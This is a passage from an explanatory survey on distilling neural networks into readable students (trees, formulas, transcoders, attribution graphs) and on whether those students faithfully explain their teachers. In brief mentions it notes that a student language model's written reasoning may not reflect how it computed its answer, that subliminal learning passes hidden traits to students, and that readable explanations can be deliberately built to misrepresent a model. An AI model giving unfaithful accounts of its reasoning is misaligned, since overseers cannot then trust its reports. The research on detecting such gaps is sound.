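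The COMPAS student was not a close copy. Its typical error was about 2 points on a scale of 1 to 10, and neither a simpler linear model nor a more complex random forest (a large group of trees) did noticeably better. Adding 3,000 cases reduced the error only from 2.0 to 1.98. Tan and colleagues suspected that COMPAS used features missing from their data. They tested this by checking whether the two additive models tended to make large errors on the same people, as they should if a missing feature affects both the score and the outcome. The errors were weakly but clearly correlated on COMPAS, with little or no correlation on the other scores. The student's race term could therefore stand partly for a missing feature that differs between groups. The results would still be evidence that the scores differ by race in a way the outcomes do not, even if COMPAS never received race as an input.

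### Trees that play games and control machines

A network that plays a game or controls a machine computes a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each state. Copying a policy is harder than copying a classifier, because a student's mistake can lead to states that the teacher would never have reached, and the student has no training examples for those.

VIPER, an algorithm from *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018), deals with this by letting the student play. The first round records the states the teacher visits and the action it takes in each. A tree trained on these examples then plays some games. The teacher labels the states the tree reached, and VIPER trains a new tree on everything collected so far. After many rounds, it keeps the best tree.

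It also gives more weight to the states that matter most, using

$$V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

where $V(s)$ is the total reward the teacher expects from state $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ is what it would expect after taking action $a$ there. The difference is large when one wrong move loses the game and small when any move will do. For the Atari game Pong, VIPER produced a tree of 769 nodes with a perfect score, while the same procedure without the weighting needed 7,967. The teacher played from the screen images, but the tree received seven numbers describing the ball and the paddle, so the tree does not explain how the network recognises either from pixels.

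Bastani and colleagues wanted trees mainly because software can prove things about them. For a simplified Pong, they extracted a tree of 31 nodes that, like its teacher, played perfectly in 50 test games. A verification program then found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the tree moved the paddle back and forth and could miss the ball. The original network did not fail from that position. The researchers added one node at the top of the tree to handle this case, and the program then proved that the corrected tree never loses.

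Tree size varied greatly with the task. Balancing a pole on a moving cart took 3 nodes, a single test with two possible actions. Controlling half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, took 9,757 nodes. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that a person can trace which rules in a deep VIPER tree led to an action but could not carry out the computation unaided.

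*Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) compares networks with distilled trees, limited to a size of 1,024, on ten control tasks. On the pole-balancing task, the tree scored 488 and the network 500, but on half-cheetah the tree scored 5,023 and the network 8,898. Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, distilled a policy for switching connections in a power grid into a tree with 199 nodes and a depth of 18. The tree chose the teacher's preferred action in 78.3% of test states, and agreement rose to 99.9% when they counted the top three actions. A random forest with 190,628 nodes matched the preferred action only 63.3% of the time. They think the likely cause was the training labels, which they had sampled at random from the teacher's action probabilities, and that the forest may have averaged over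 the inconsistencies.

### Formulas for the parts of a network

Symbolic regression searches through many combinations of operations for a short formula that fits a set of data well. The search becomes impractical when there are many input variables. Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues made it manageable in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (2020) by training a network made of separate parts and fitting a formula to each. If each of two parts has a billion candidate formulas, searching for them separately means considering two billion formulas instead of the $10^{18}$ combinations in a joint search.

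Cranmer and colleagues used graph networks, which suit systems of interacting objects. One part of the network takes a pair of objects and computes a message, which is a short list of numbers. The network adds up the messages that each object receives, and a second part turns the sum into a prediction about that object. This resembles Newtonian mechanics, where the forces on a body add up and determine its acceleration. During training, a penalty on large messages pushed the network to use as few numbers as possible. The researchers then recorded each part's inputs and outputs and fitted formulas to them. Finally, they replaced the parts with the formulas and refitted the constants to the original data.

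For particles connected by simulated springs, the penalised network's messages matched the true forces almost perfectly, apart from a change of axes, and symbolic regression recovered the correct law. In an otherwise identical network without the penalty, the messages were almost unrelated to the forces. For electrically charged particles, however, the messages matched the forces only when the researchers set the message length to the number of spatial dimensions.

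They also applied the method to a problem with no known answer, predicting how much denser than its surroundings a clump of dark matter is in a simulated universe. The resulting formula for clump $i$ was

$$\hat\delta_i = C_1 + \frac{e_i}{C_2 + C_3 M_i}, \qquad e_i = \sum_{j \neq i} \frac{C_4 + M_j}{C_5 + (C_6\,|r_i - r_j|)^{C_7}}$$

where $M$ is mass, $r$ is position and the $C$s are fitted constants. Most of it is easy to interpret, since $e_i$ adds up the neighbouring clumps and gives more weight to those that are heavy or close. Its average error was 0.0882, against 0.121 for a formula designed by hand.

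When Cranmer and colleagues withheld the densest fifth of the clumps from training and then tested on them, the formula had an error of 0.0892 and the network 0.142. The formula's much lower error is a good result for physics, but it means the formula's predictions must have differed from the network's on those clumps, which makes it a weaker description of the network. Refitting the constants to the data also brings the formula closer to the real system, but not necessarily to the network.

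### LIME fits a student around one input

LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, also fits a simple model to a network's outputs, but only near one input. As Frosst and Hinton describe it, the method samples nearby inputs, queries the network on them and fits an explainable model to the outputs. The simple model uses the presence or absence of recognisable components, such as words in a film review. One would delete different sets of words from the review, record the classifier's score for each shortened version and estimate how much each word contributed.

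TREPAN also queries the network on artificial inputs, but it builds one tree to cover all of them. A LIME model can be much simpler than that tree because it only has to match the network in a small region. However, its weights may not apply to another review.

### Rules and programs from language models

Recent attempts to distil large language models into readable form have succeeded on narrow classification tasks. *J-Miner* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) extracts rules from language models fine-tuned to make a single yes-or-no decision. The method finds variables in the model's internal activations, names each with a word from the vocabulary, and learns one set of rules for all inputs. Across six tasks, rules with one variable reproduced 76.7% of the classifier's decisions on average, and rules with 16 variables reproduced 88.8%. Random guessing would reproduce about 50%. Applying the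 rules without the original classifier requires a small additional model to predict the variables from the text, and the rules don't explain how the text leads to those variables.

Other researchers use language models to write the readable classifier. *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data* (2026) describes CLIPPER, a system in which a language model writes rules as executable code, guided by labelled examples. On tables of data, its rules matched or beat those from SLIPPER, a conventional rule-learning program, and on text they were much better. *From Prompts to Trees* (2026) addresses tasks with only a few labelled examples. A language model proposes individual rules, and a statistical procedure arranges them into a decision tree. The rules may be inaccurate on subjects the language model doesn't know.

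Both papers call this distilling the language model's knowledge. But the classifiers are built to predict the correct labels rather than a teacher's outputs, so their accuracy does not show whether the language model would classify the same cases the same way, let alone for the same reasons.

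## Does a student that agrees with its teacher explain it?

The case for explaining a network through a readable student is a short argument:

1. The student gives the same outputs as the teacher.
2. A person can read how the student reaches its outputs.
3. Therefore, the teacher reaches its outputs in the same way.

The conclusion depends on the first two statements and on Jacovi and Goldberg's model assumption, that models with matching outputs also reason the same way. A student can therefore fail to explain its teacher either because its outputs differ or because it reaches the same outputs through different reasoning. How much either failure matters depends on what people want the student for.

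### Replacing, explaining and comparing

Frosst and Hinton use their tree in place of the network, so they do not need the argument, only a tree that is readable and accurate enough for the job. Disagreement with the network is not a fault in itself, since a tree that corrected some of the network's errors would be a better replacement. But what people learn about the replacement applies only to it. For instance, the proof that Bastani and colleagues' corrected Pong tree never loses does not apply to the network they extracted it from.

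Liu and colleagues instead present their tree as a post-hoc, global interpretation of a trained network, and this use depends on every step of the argument.

Tan and colleagues' audit of COMPAS relies on weaker assumptions. It compares a model of the risk scores with a model of actual outcomes, and these had to fit well enough for the differences between them to reflect differences between scores and outcomes. If both models missed the same effect in the same way, subtracting one graph from the other would cancel the error. The researchers also didn't have to claim that COMPAS itself adds up a contribution from each feature, as the student does.

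Some researchers also use a student to learn about the world, as Frosst and Hinton did when they inferred from their Connect4 tree that there are two types of game. Oh and Jin argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that even a reliable model with a faithful explanation does not justify a claim about the phenomenon. The model and explanation can suggest a hypothesis, which then needs outside evidence. For Connect4, someone could look for the two types in the recorded positions without using the tree.

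### What two accuracies reveal about agreement

In *Towards a theory of model distillation*, Boix-Adserà measures a student's error as the probability that it gives a different answer from the teacher:

$$d = \Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[g(x) \neq f(x)\big]$$

Here $f$ is the teacher, $g$ is the student and $\mathcal{D}$ is the source of the inputs. Frosst and Hinton did not report this figure for their trees, but the accuracies of the two models limit what it can be. If the teacher's accuracy is $a_t$ and the student's is $a_s$, then

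$$|a_t - a_s| \;\leq\; d \;\leq\; (1-a_t) + (1-a_s)$$

The lower limit holds because the models disagree whenever exactly one of them is right. The upper limit holds because they agree whenever both are right, so they can disagree only where at least one makes an error. Applied to trees trained with and without a teacher, the formula gives these ranges:

| Tree | Teacher's accuracy | Tree's accuracy | Disagreement |
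|---|---|---|---|
| Soft tree, MNIST, labels only | 99.21% | 94.45% | 4.76% to 6.34% |
| Soft tree, MNIST, distilled | 99.21% | 96.76% | 2.45% to 4.03% |
| Soft tree, Letter, labels only | 95.9% | 78.0% | 17.9% to 26.1% |
| Soft tree, Letter, distilled | 95.9% | 81.0% | 14.9% to 23.1% |
| Liu and colleagues' tree, Connect4, distilled | 86.62% | 73.42% | 13.20% to 39.96% |

On MNIST, the distilled tree and its teacher gave different answers on between 245 and 403 of the 10,000 test images. The tree trained only on labels also agreed with the teacher on at least 93.66% of the images. Distillation added between 0.73 and 3.89 percentage points to the agreement, most of which comes from both models usually being right. On Letter, the two trees' possible ranges of agreement with the teacher overlap, so the accuracies do not show that distillation brought the tree closer to its teacher.

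The accuracies also don't show whether the tree makes the same mistakes as the network. The MNIST network misclassified 79 test images. If disagreement was at the lower limit, the tree made the same mistake on all 79, and if it was at the upper limit, the tree classified all 79 correctly. Anyone using the tree to find out why the network misclassified an image would need to know whether the tree made the same mistake.

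Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, warn against inferring too much from agreement between models. Suppose three independently trained models are 55%, 75% and 95% accurate. The weakest can agree with the strongest on at most 60% of cases, while the middle one must agree with the strongest on at least 70%, even though neither was distilled from it.

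To separate copying from shared competence, they distilled a second student from a different, independently trained teacher and measured how often it agreed with the first teacher. It often agreed nearly as much as the student trained to copy that teacher. A similar test for a readable student would show how much of its fidelity is specific to its own teacher.

### Students that could match their teacher but don't

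Distillation can produce a nearly perfect copy of the teacher on an easy task. Stanton and colleagues trained a small digit classifier on only 200 MNIST images, reaching about 85% accuracy, and distilled it into a student of the same design. With enough extra images of handwritten characters in the transfer set, the student gave the same answer as the teacher on over 99% of the test images. Since the teacher was wrong on about 15% of them, the student must have copied nearly all its mistakes.

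The results were much worse on the CIFAR-100 photographs. The student and teacher again had the same design, so at least one setting of the student's weights would match the teacher exactly. But they agreed on fewer than 80% of the test images, even when the researchers added artificial images to the transfer set. Agreement reached 86% with a group of five networks as the teacher and the best of several ways of varying the training images. The students trained only on soft targets, so the correct labels could not have caused the disagreement. The researchers also found low fidelity with another network design, on a larger image dataset and in classifying the sentiment of film reviews.

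A student may disagree with its teacher on new images because the transfer set contained too little information to determine what the student should do on them, or because training failed to match the teacher even on the transfer set. Stanton and colleagues found that the second was the main obstacle. With 50,000 artificial images in the transfer set, the student agreed with its teacher on 95% of the images it had trained on. When they rotated, flipped and recoloured the training images, agreement on those images fell to 60%.

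Longer training helped only a little. A smaller network agreed with its teacher on 79% of the training images after 300 passes through the data and 83.3% after 5,000. The researchers then gave the student a head start by mixing the teacher's final weights $\theta_t$ with random weights $\theta_r$:

$$\theta_s = \lambda\theta_t + (1-\lambda)\theta_r$$

When $\lambda$ was 0.25 or less, training still ended with substantial disagreement. At 0.375, the student reached nearly 100% agreement. A matching set of weights existed, but training reached it only when the student started fairly close to it.

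These students were neural networks. A soft decision tree also learns in small steps and might get stuck for similar reasons, and its form limits it too.

Low fidelity can go unnoticed because a student may become more accurate without becoming a better copy. With a small transfer set, the CIFAR-100 student was more accurate than its teacher, which would be impossible for a perfect copy. As the transfer set grew, its agreement with the teacher rose and its accuracy fell. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025), however, found that across several datasets and dataset sizes, students that agreed more with a teacher of the same design also tended to gain more accuracy from distillation, though fidelity was always below 100%. An improvement in accuracy is therefore some evidence of copying, but it does not replace measuring agreement.

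### Agreement on unfamiliar inputs

A fidelity score applies only to the kind of inputs used to measure it. If a student and teacher agree on all of 300 randomly chosen inputs, one can be about 95% confident that they disagree on less than 1% of inputs from the same source, since $0.99^{300}$ is about 0.05. The calculation does not cover inputs from other sources, yet people often want an explanation so that they can predict what a network will do in new situations.

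Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) found in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* that simplified models can fail at this even when they fit familiar inputs almost perfectly. They simplified one part of a trained network instead of distilling a student. Leaving the rest of the network in place should give the simplified model a better chance of resembling the original.

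Their first networks were small transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, trained to predict closing brackets in sequences with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. The researchers simplified the vectors from which a network computes its attention weights, keeping only the few dimensions that captured most of their variation on 1,000 training sequences. With just four dimensions, the simplified and original networks made the same prediction nearly 100% of the time on familiar patterns of brackets. On unfamiliar patterns, the original network remained almost perfectly accurate, but the simplified one's predictions differed considerably, so someone who studied only the simplified version would have underestimated how well the original handled new patterns.

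Another simplification, which gave all the attention weight to the highest-scoring position, had the opposite effect. It closely matched the original network on new patterns, but it was slightly more accurate when the brackets were nested more deeply than in training, where the original got about 75% right. Someone relying on the simplified version would have expected the original to perform better on these deeper patterns than it did.

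Friedman and colleagues also trained larger networks to complete code, using only Java functions. They simplified one attention head at a time, where a head is one of several attention computations that run in parallel. For one head, the simplified and original networks made the same prediction in 75% of cases in Java and as few as 61% in other programming languages when completing a word that had appeared earlier in the function. The gap between Java and the other languages was smaller for spaces and common keywords, which a network can often predict from nearby characters.

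The researchers suggest that the simplified vectors kept coarse features, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, and lost finer ones that mattered only in harder cases. A distilled student could go wrong in a similar way, because it is trained to match the teacher only on the transfer set. Cranmer and colleagues' dark-matter formula, for example, must have diverged from its network on the withheld data.

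### The same answers for different reasons

Even if a student agreed with its teacher on every possible input, that would not prove that it works the same way. Frosst and Hinton reject that assumption for their own tree, which they built to work "in a completely different way" from the network. The tree relies on a hierarchy of decisions rather than the network's hierarchy of features. A reader can see which filters led the tree to choose 3 over 8, but the network may never have made that choice as a separate step.

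Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, makes a broader objection to explaining one model with another. In her words, "Explanations must be wrong." If an explanation were completely faithful to the original model, it would equal the original, and nobody would need the original. Any other explanation is wrong about some inputs. An explanatory model that agrees with the original 90% of the time gives a wrong explanation the other 10% of the time. Rudin argues that if people cannot tell whether a particular explanation is correct, they cannot trust the explanation or the model it describes.

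Anyone with access to both the student and the teacher can run them on the case at hand and discard the student's explanation if their outputs differ. But when the outputs match, this check cannot show whether the two models reached them in the same way, which Rudin considers the more important problem.

Rudin's example is a model that predicts whether someone will be arrested after release from prison. Most such models use age and criminal history but not race. Because both are correlated with race, a second model could reproduce many of the predictions with a rule based on race. Used as an explanation, that rule would attribute a defendant's predicted arrest to their being Black, even though the original model never received their race as an input. Rudin thinks this may have happened when the news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS and concluded from its race term that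 COMPAS depended on race. She says it is entirely possible that COMPAS does not depend on race beyond race's correlation with age and criminal history.

Rudin's claim that a completely faithful explanation would equal the original model depends on whether being faithful means matching only the model's outputs or also how it computes them. A student with the same output as its teacher on every input could replace the teacher for making decisions, but it might compute those outputs differently, so it would not necessarily explain the teacher.

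Rudin suggests calling many of these models "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations. That name would fit Tan and colleagues' audit, which describes how scores vary with people's features, but not a claim that a tree shows how a network produces its predictions.

For high-stakes decisions, Rudin would rather use an interpretable model from the start. One of her examples is a list of three rules, based on age and number of past crimes, that predicts reoffending as accurately as COMPAS. According to *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), she proposed barring opaque models from decisions that deeply affect people's lives unless the deployer can prove that no interpretable model has similar accuracy. This rule would probably exclude most opaque models from such decisions.

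This is more convincing for some tasks than for others. Rudin says that simple and complex models often perform about equally well on structured data with meaningful features, such as age and past offences. On images, Frosst and Hinton's tree made far more errors than the network it was trained to imitate. Rudin agrees that deep networks have a large advantage in image recognition, but thinks engineers can make them interpretable in some ways without losing accuracy.

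### Approximate explanations for a stated purpose

Some philosophers reply that an explanation can be useful without being exactly true. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, points out that the natural sciences routinely use idealisations, which are deliberate distortions such as a frictionless surface. If explanations had to be perfectly accurate, much of science would explain nothing. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) also holds that approximate explanations can help users understand a model, as long as users know where the explanations depart from it.

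That condition is hard for a distilled student to meet. A physicist who ignores friction knows what she has left out and can often estimate the effect. A student's errors are whatever remains after training, and researchers can't tell where they are from an overall fidelity of 96%. They would have to report agreement separately for different kinds of input, including the cases the teacher gets wrong. Someone can also deliberately build a readable student that misrepresents its teacher.

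*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) offers a more precise way to relate an explanation to its purpose. It treats an explanation as a simpler model that answers a chosen set of questions about the original. For a question $q$, let $A(q)$ be the true answer and $S_e(q)$ the answer given by explanation $e$. A function $D$ measures how far apart they are, and $\mu$ specifies which questions matter and how much. The average error is then

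$$R(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\big[D\big(A(q), S_e(q)\big)\big]$$

Ordinary fidelity is the special case in which every question is about the teacher's output on an input from the test data. A student can have a low average error on those questions but a high one on questions about the effects of changing a feature or a hidden unit.

Incompatible explanations can fit equally well if the chosen questions don't distinguish between them. Suppose one student of a risk score uses race and another uses age and past offences, and both reproduce the scores on past cases. An auditor who can submit altered records could tell them apart by changing only a person's recorded race and checking the new score. Tan and colleagues could not do this for COMPAS because they had only past cases.

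The same problem can arise when researchers repeat distillation with new data. *Towards a theory of model distillation* cites work showing that distillation can require a large amount of data before repeated attempts consistently produce the same student. If two trees distilled from one network make the same predictions but split on different features, they cannot both describe the sequence of steps the network takes, though either might still summarize its predictions well.

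### Recovering a tree that a network already computes

Boix-Adserà sets out conditions under which the step from student to teacher is better justified. Suppose a network's outputs match those of some small decision tree, although the network does not store the tree in any explicit form. In a tree with yes-or-no inputs, each path starting at the root corresponds to a statement such as "$x_3$ is true and $x_7$ is false". The theory assumes that the network's hidden units encode all these statements in a simple way. If $\varphi(x)$ lists the activations of the hidden units for input $x$, then for every path $S$ there is a list of weights $w_S$, limited in size, such that

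$$w_S \cdot \varphi(x) = \text{AND}_S(x) \quad \text{for all } x$$

The right-hand side is 1 when an input satisfies every condition on the path and 0 otherwise. A weighted sum of hidden units can therefore show whether the input satisfies them all. Boix-Adserà calls this the linear representation hypothesis and cites many studies that support it for other kinds of features.

His algorithm starts with an empty path and tries adding each possible condition. For each candidate path, it fits a weighted sum of the hidden units and checks whether the sum predicts whether the path's conditions hold. It keeps the paths that pass and extends each by one more condition. The search remains manageable because a network with weights of limited size cannot encode too many paths in this way. Finally, it assembles the remaining paths into the tree that agrees best with the network's outputs.

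He tested it on networks trained to reproduce random trees with 100 yes-or-no inputs and depths from two to five. For the deepest trees, the most thorough search examined about 0.02% of the possible paths. In four of five cases it recovered a tree that was correct on every input, and in the fifth the tree was correct on 97% of inputs. When the search kept only ten paths at each step, the recovered trees were correct on between 69% and 81% of inputs.

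This is stronger evidence about the network than matching outputs, because the algorithm also finds the tree's intermediate steps in the hidden units. But finding a step there does not prove that the network uses it. Testing that would require changing the relevant activations and checking whether the output changes as the tree predicts. The networks in the experiment also learned from data that trees had generated, so a correct tree existed. Boix-Adserà says one should not expect to distil arbitrary networks into simpler models. For a network that recognises photographs, there may be no small tree to recover.

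### What neural students inherit

Most students are ordinary neural networks, whose reasoning nobody can read directly. Researchers can still test whether a student relies on the same parts of an input as its teacher. If it does not, then agreement in outputs is poor evidence that two networks share the same reasons, even when their designs are similar.

Alharbi, Vu and Thai (2021), in *Learning Interpretation with Explainable Knowledge Distillation*, compared a teacher that was 93.78% accurate on small photographs in ten classes with a smaller distilled student that was 90.2% accurate. They applied LIME, SHAP and GradCAM to both networks. LIME and SHAP estimate the importance of parts of an image by changing them, while GradCAM uses gradients in the network's last convolutional layer. For images that both networks classified correctly, they scored how far the two networks' most important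 regions overlapped and counted for or against the same class. The scores were 68.3% with SHAP, 56.1% with GradCAM and 50.1% with LIME.

They then added a component trained to reproduce the teacher's SHAP explanations and fed its output into the student. The scores rose only to 70.5%, 62% and 54.4%. All of these scores are hard to judge because the researchers give none for a student trained without a teacher. Some of the mismatch could also come from the explanation methods, which may describe either network incorrectly. Ojha and colleagues, by contrast, found that students come to resemble their teachers in how they locate objects. Students probably inherit part of what their teachers rely on, but how much depends on the measure.

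Similar hidden layers do not guarantee similar outputs either. Stanton and colleagues compared the hidden activations of CIFAR-100 students and teachers and found similarity scores between 0.89 and 0.94, where 1 is the closest match. The students still disagreed with their teachers on about 23% of test images. Starting the student from the teacher's initial weights raised the similarity slightly but did not improve agreement.

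A student's hidden units may be easier to describe than those of a network trained in the usual way. Chen and Calvet (2025), in *Knowledge Distillation*, describe an experiment by Han and colleagues (2023), who counted "concept detectors". To find them, the method marks the areas of each image where a unit's activation is among its highest 0.5%. It then compares these areas with regions that people have labelled as, for instance, a cat or the sky. The unit counts as a detector if

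$$\frac{\text{area in both}}{\text{area in either}} > 0.05$$

Distillation increased the number of concept detectors, while label smoothing reduced it. Han and colleagues attribute the difference to information about similar classes, which the soft targets contain and label smoothing does not provide. A student trained to assign some probability to other breeds for an image of a golden retriever may learn features that dogs share and rely less on the background.

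The standard for a detector is low. If a unit marks 100 pixels and a cat covers 100 pixels, an overlap of 10 is enough. The result suggests that distillation can make a network somewhat easier to interpret, but it concerns only the student's units, so it doesn't show that the teacher has the same detectors or uses them in the same way.

Students can also acquire abilities that do not appear to be present in the outputs they match, as in Cloud and colleagues' subliminal learning experiment with digits. Researchers may therefore learn little about what else a student has inherited by checking that it agrees with its teacher on the outputs they compare.

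A student language model can train on a teacher's written reasoning as well as its answers. The student learns to produce similar text, but that text may not describe how the teacher reached its answer, and the student may not use the reasoning it writes. Even readable reasoning from the student therefore needs a separate test of faithfulness, such as changing a step and checking whether the answer changes accordingly.

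## Readable substitutes for parts of a language model

No tree small enough to read could reproduce everything a large language model does, so researchers have instead trained more readable components to reproduce the output of one part of the model at a time. The two main examples are *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) and *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025). The procedure has the same structure as distillation, though neither group calls it that. The original part is the teacher, the substitute is the student, and the transfer set consists of the numbers the original part receives while the model processes ordinary text. The substitute must match the model's intermediate results, so it has less freedom than a student that only has to match final answers, but it could still compute those results differently from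 the original part.

### Transcoders

A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token, and every layer adds to these numbers in two steps. First, attention brings in information from other tokens. Then a small network with one hidden layer, called the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), processes each token separately. The MLP's hidden units, or neurons, are hard to label individually.

A transcoder is a substitute for one MLP. It has far more hidden units, called features, but only a few are active at a time. For an MLP input $x$, it computes

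$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad TC(x) = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each row of $W_{enc}$ determines how strongly one feature activates, and the matching column of $W_{dec}$ is what that feature adds to the output. Training minimises

$$L = \|\text{MLP}(x) - TC(x)\|^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

The first term is the squared difference between the copy's output and the original MLP's, much like the difference between logits that Ba and Caruana minimised. The second term sums the activations, so a larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer features active but makes the copy less accurate.

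A sparse autoencoder, an older and more widely used tool, has the same form as a transcoder but learns to reproduce its own input. It can therefore break down what the model represents at one point, but not how an MLP turns one representation into the next. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) compares the two methods on a network whose MLP computation is known by design. The average similarity between learned and true feature vectors was 52.6% higher for the transcoder than for the autoencoder.

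Transcoders also make it possible to trace connections between layers. If feature $i$ adds the vector $d_i$ to the output, and a later feature $j$ has the input weights $e_j$, then $i$ contributes directly to $j$ by the amount

$$z_i\,(d_i \cdot e_j)$$

The part in brackets is the same for every input. Dunefsky and colleagues used such connections to work out what a randomly chosen feature in GPT-2 small responds to, without looking at the text that activates it. They traced it back to features for semicolons, surnames, years and an opening bracket, and guessed that it responded to semicolons in academic citations. When they then read the text, the guess proved correct. In a separate blind comparison, they found an interpretable pattern in 41 of 50 transcoder features and 38 of 50 autoencoder features.

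They also studied how GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1737 to 17" with a later year. Much of this ability depends on one late MLP. In the transcoder for that MLP, a few features recovered most of the model's performance. Each was active for a certain range of years and raised the probability of the years that follow. With fewer than 24 units, transcoder features did better than the same number of original neurons. Adding the 24th feature made performance drop sharply, and even the full transcoder did not match the original MLP. The researchers removed features from the transcoder, so the test shows which transcoder features the task requires. It does not show that the original neurons divide up the years in the same way.

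Comparing how a transcoder and the original MLP respond to small changes in their input gives more direct evidence. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) does this for six transcoders trained on Google's Gemma 3 models. In late layers, the transcoders' responses matched the MLP's less closely than those of a simpler substitute that uses a small selection of the MLP's own neurons. The gap was 0.1 to 0.2 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Many transcoder features were close to single neurons, and these features accounted for almost all of the match. The other features helped reproduce the MLP's output but explained little of how it changes with the input.

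### Replacing every MLP

Ameisen and colleagues, at Anthropic, extended the idea to all of a model's MLPs together. In their cross-layer transcoder, a feature takes its input at one layer and can add to the reconstructed MLP output at that layer and every later one. The reconstruction at layer $\ell$ is

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{k \to \ell}\, a^{k}$$

where $a^k$ lists the feature activations at layer $k$. Putting these reconstructions in place of the MLP outputs gives what they call a replacement model. The attention layers stay as they were.

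The largest version for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, about 88 of them active per token. Its most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of test prompts. These prompts were harder than average because the researchers left out any that the original model got wrong or answered with more than 80% confidence. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a replacement of a small Qwen-3 model on its own set of prompts. The two figures are not comparable because agreement depends heavily on the choice of prompts.

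Small errors build up from layer to layer, so Anthropic's researchers do not use this model directly to explain a prompt. They first run the original on the prompt and record how far each reconstruction misses the true MLP output:

$$\epsilon^{\ell} = y^{\ell} - \hat{y}^{\ell}$$

They then add these error terms back as constants, and fix the attention weights and the model's normalisation factors at their values from the original run. This "local replacement model" gives exactly the same output as the original model. The match is guaranteed because, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains, the error terms absorb whatever the transcoder misses. Even a very poor transcoder would produce a perfect match, so the match is no evidence that the features compute the answer as the original model does.

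### A graph for one prompt

With attention and normalisation fixed, the input to each feature is a plain sum of contributions from earlier features, the prompt's tokens and the error terms. The contribution of source $s$ to target $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s\to t}$ is the weight between them on this prompt. An attribution graph draws these contributions as arrows leading from the prompt to the possible next tokens. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. Removing the least influential parts typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and costs about 20% of the behaviour explained. The researchers then group similar features by hand.

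For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model, shows several parallel paths. In the path for the last digits, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 lead to a feature for that combination, which favours answers ending in 5. Other paths estimate the sum at about 92, and together the paths produce 95.

The researchers checked this by changing activations in Claude itself. When they reversed the sign of the features for "ends in 6", the last-digit path weakened, the size estimate stayed mostly intact, and the model answered 98. Reversing the features for the rough size of either number weakened the size path and left the last digits unchanged. This is good evidence that the original model also handles size and last digits separately. The graph was less reliable on details. The answer 98 would make sense if the model had added 9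 to itself, but by the same reasoning, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, and the model answered 91.

A successful intervention does not always confirm an attribution graph. Ameisen and colleagues note that their procedure almost guarantees the direct effect of one feature on the next, so only effects further along a path are a real test of the graph. They also typically chose the layers where an intervention had the greatest effect. In a broader test on 20 prompts, they removed features one at a time and found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the effects on later features and those the graph predicted. When they made the same change in the original model and the local replacement model, the resulting changes were similar one layer later (about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction) but diverged over subsequent layers. An attribution graph is therefore more reliable for neighbouring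 steps than for long chains of steps.

### Steps that the graph leaves out

Error terms can make a graph uninformative. When a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled capital letters, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, and the researchers could not trace why the model refused.

Researchers measure this problem with two scores. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt through features rather than to error terms. The completeness score gives partial credit for each important node whose inputs are mostly features or tokens. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which describes an open software library, reports scores of about 0.8 and 0.95 for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) shows that the two scores can respond very differently to the same change. After a single fact stored in a model was edited, error terms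 made up for what the old transcoder no longer described. On prompts about that fact, the transcoder's replacement score fell by a median of about 0.3, while its completeness score fell by only about 0.06.

Cross-layer features can also skip steps that the original model takes. For the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer gave a chain of seven steps made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version merged these steps into features at layer 1. The result is easier to read, but it hid an interaction in which features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforced each other. If that interaction also occurs in the original model, the simpler graph misrepresents how the model works.

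*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) tests this on a toy network that performs logical operations and whose true steps the researchers knew. The transcoder could replace a computation of several successive steps with a sum of single steps and still match the network's behaviour. The sparsity penalty can encourage this, since a feature that adds directly to later layers may make an intermediate feature unnecessary. A post on the forum LessWrong with the same title adds preliminary evidence from real language models, where per-layer and cross-layer transcoders sometimes gave sharply different accounts of the same behaviour.

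Because the graph holds attention fixed, it also cannot explain why the model attends to one part of the text rather than another. For example, Claude answered B when asked whether the Second World War ended in (A) 1776, (B) 1945 or (C) 1865. The graph showed information moving from option B to the answer, but not why the model had selected that option, because the selection took place in the attention weights. Later work has begun to explain those weights.

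### Transformers trained with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to avoid the need for a substitute. They trained transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about 1 in 1,000 weights was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections to follow.

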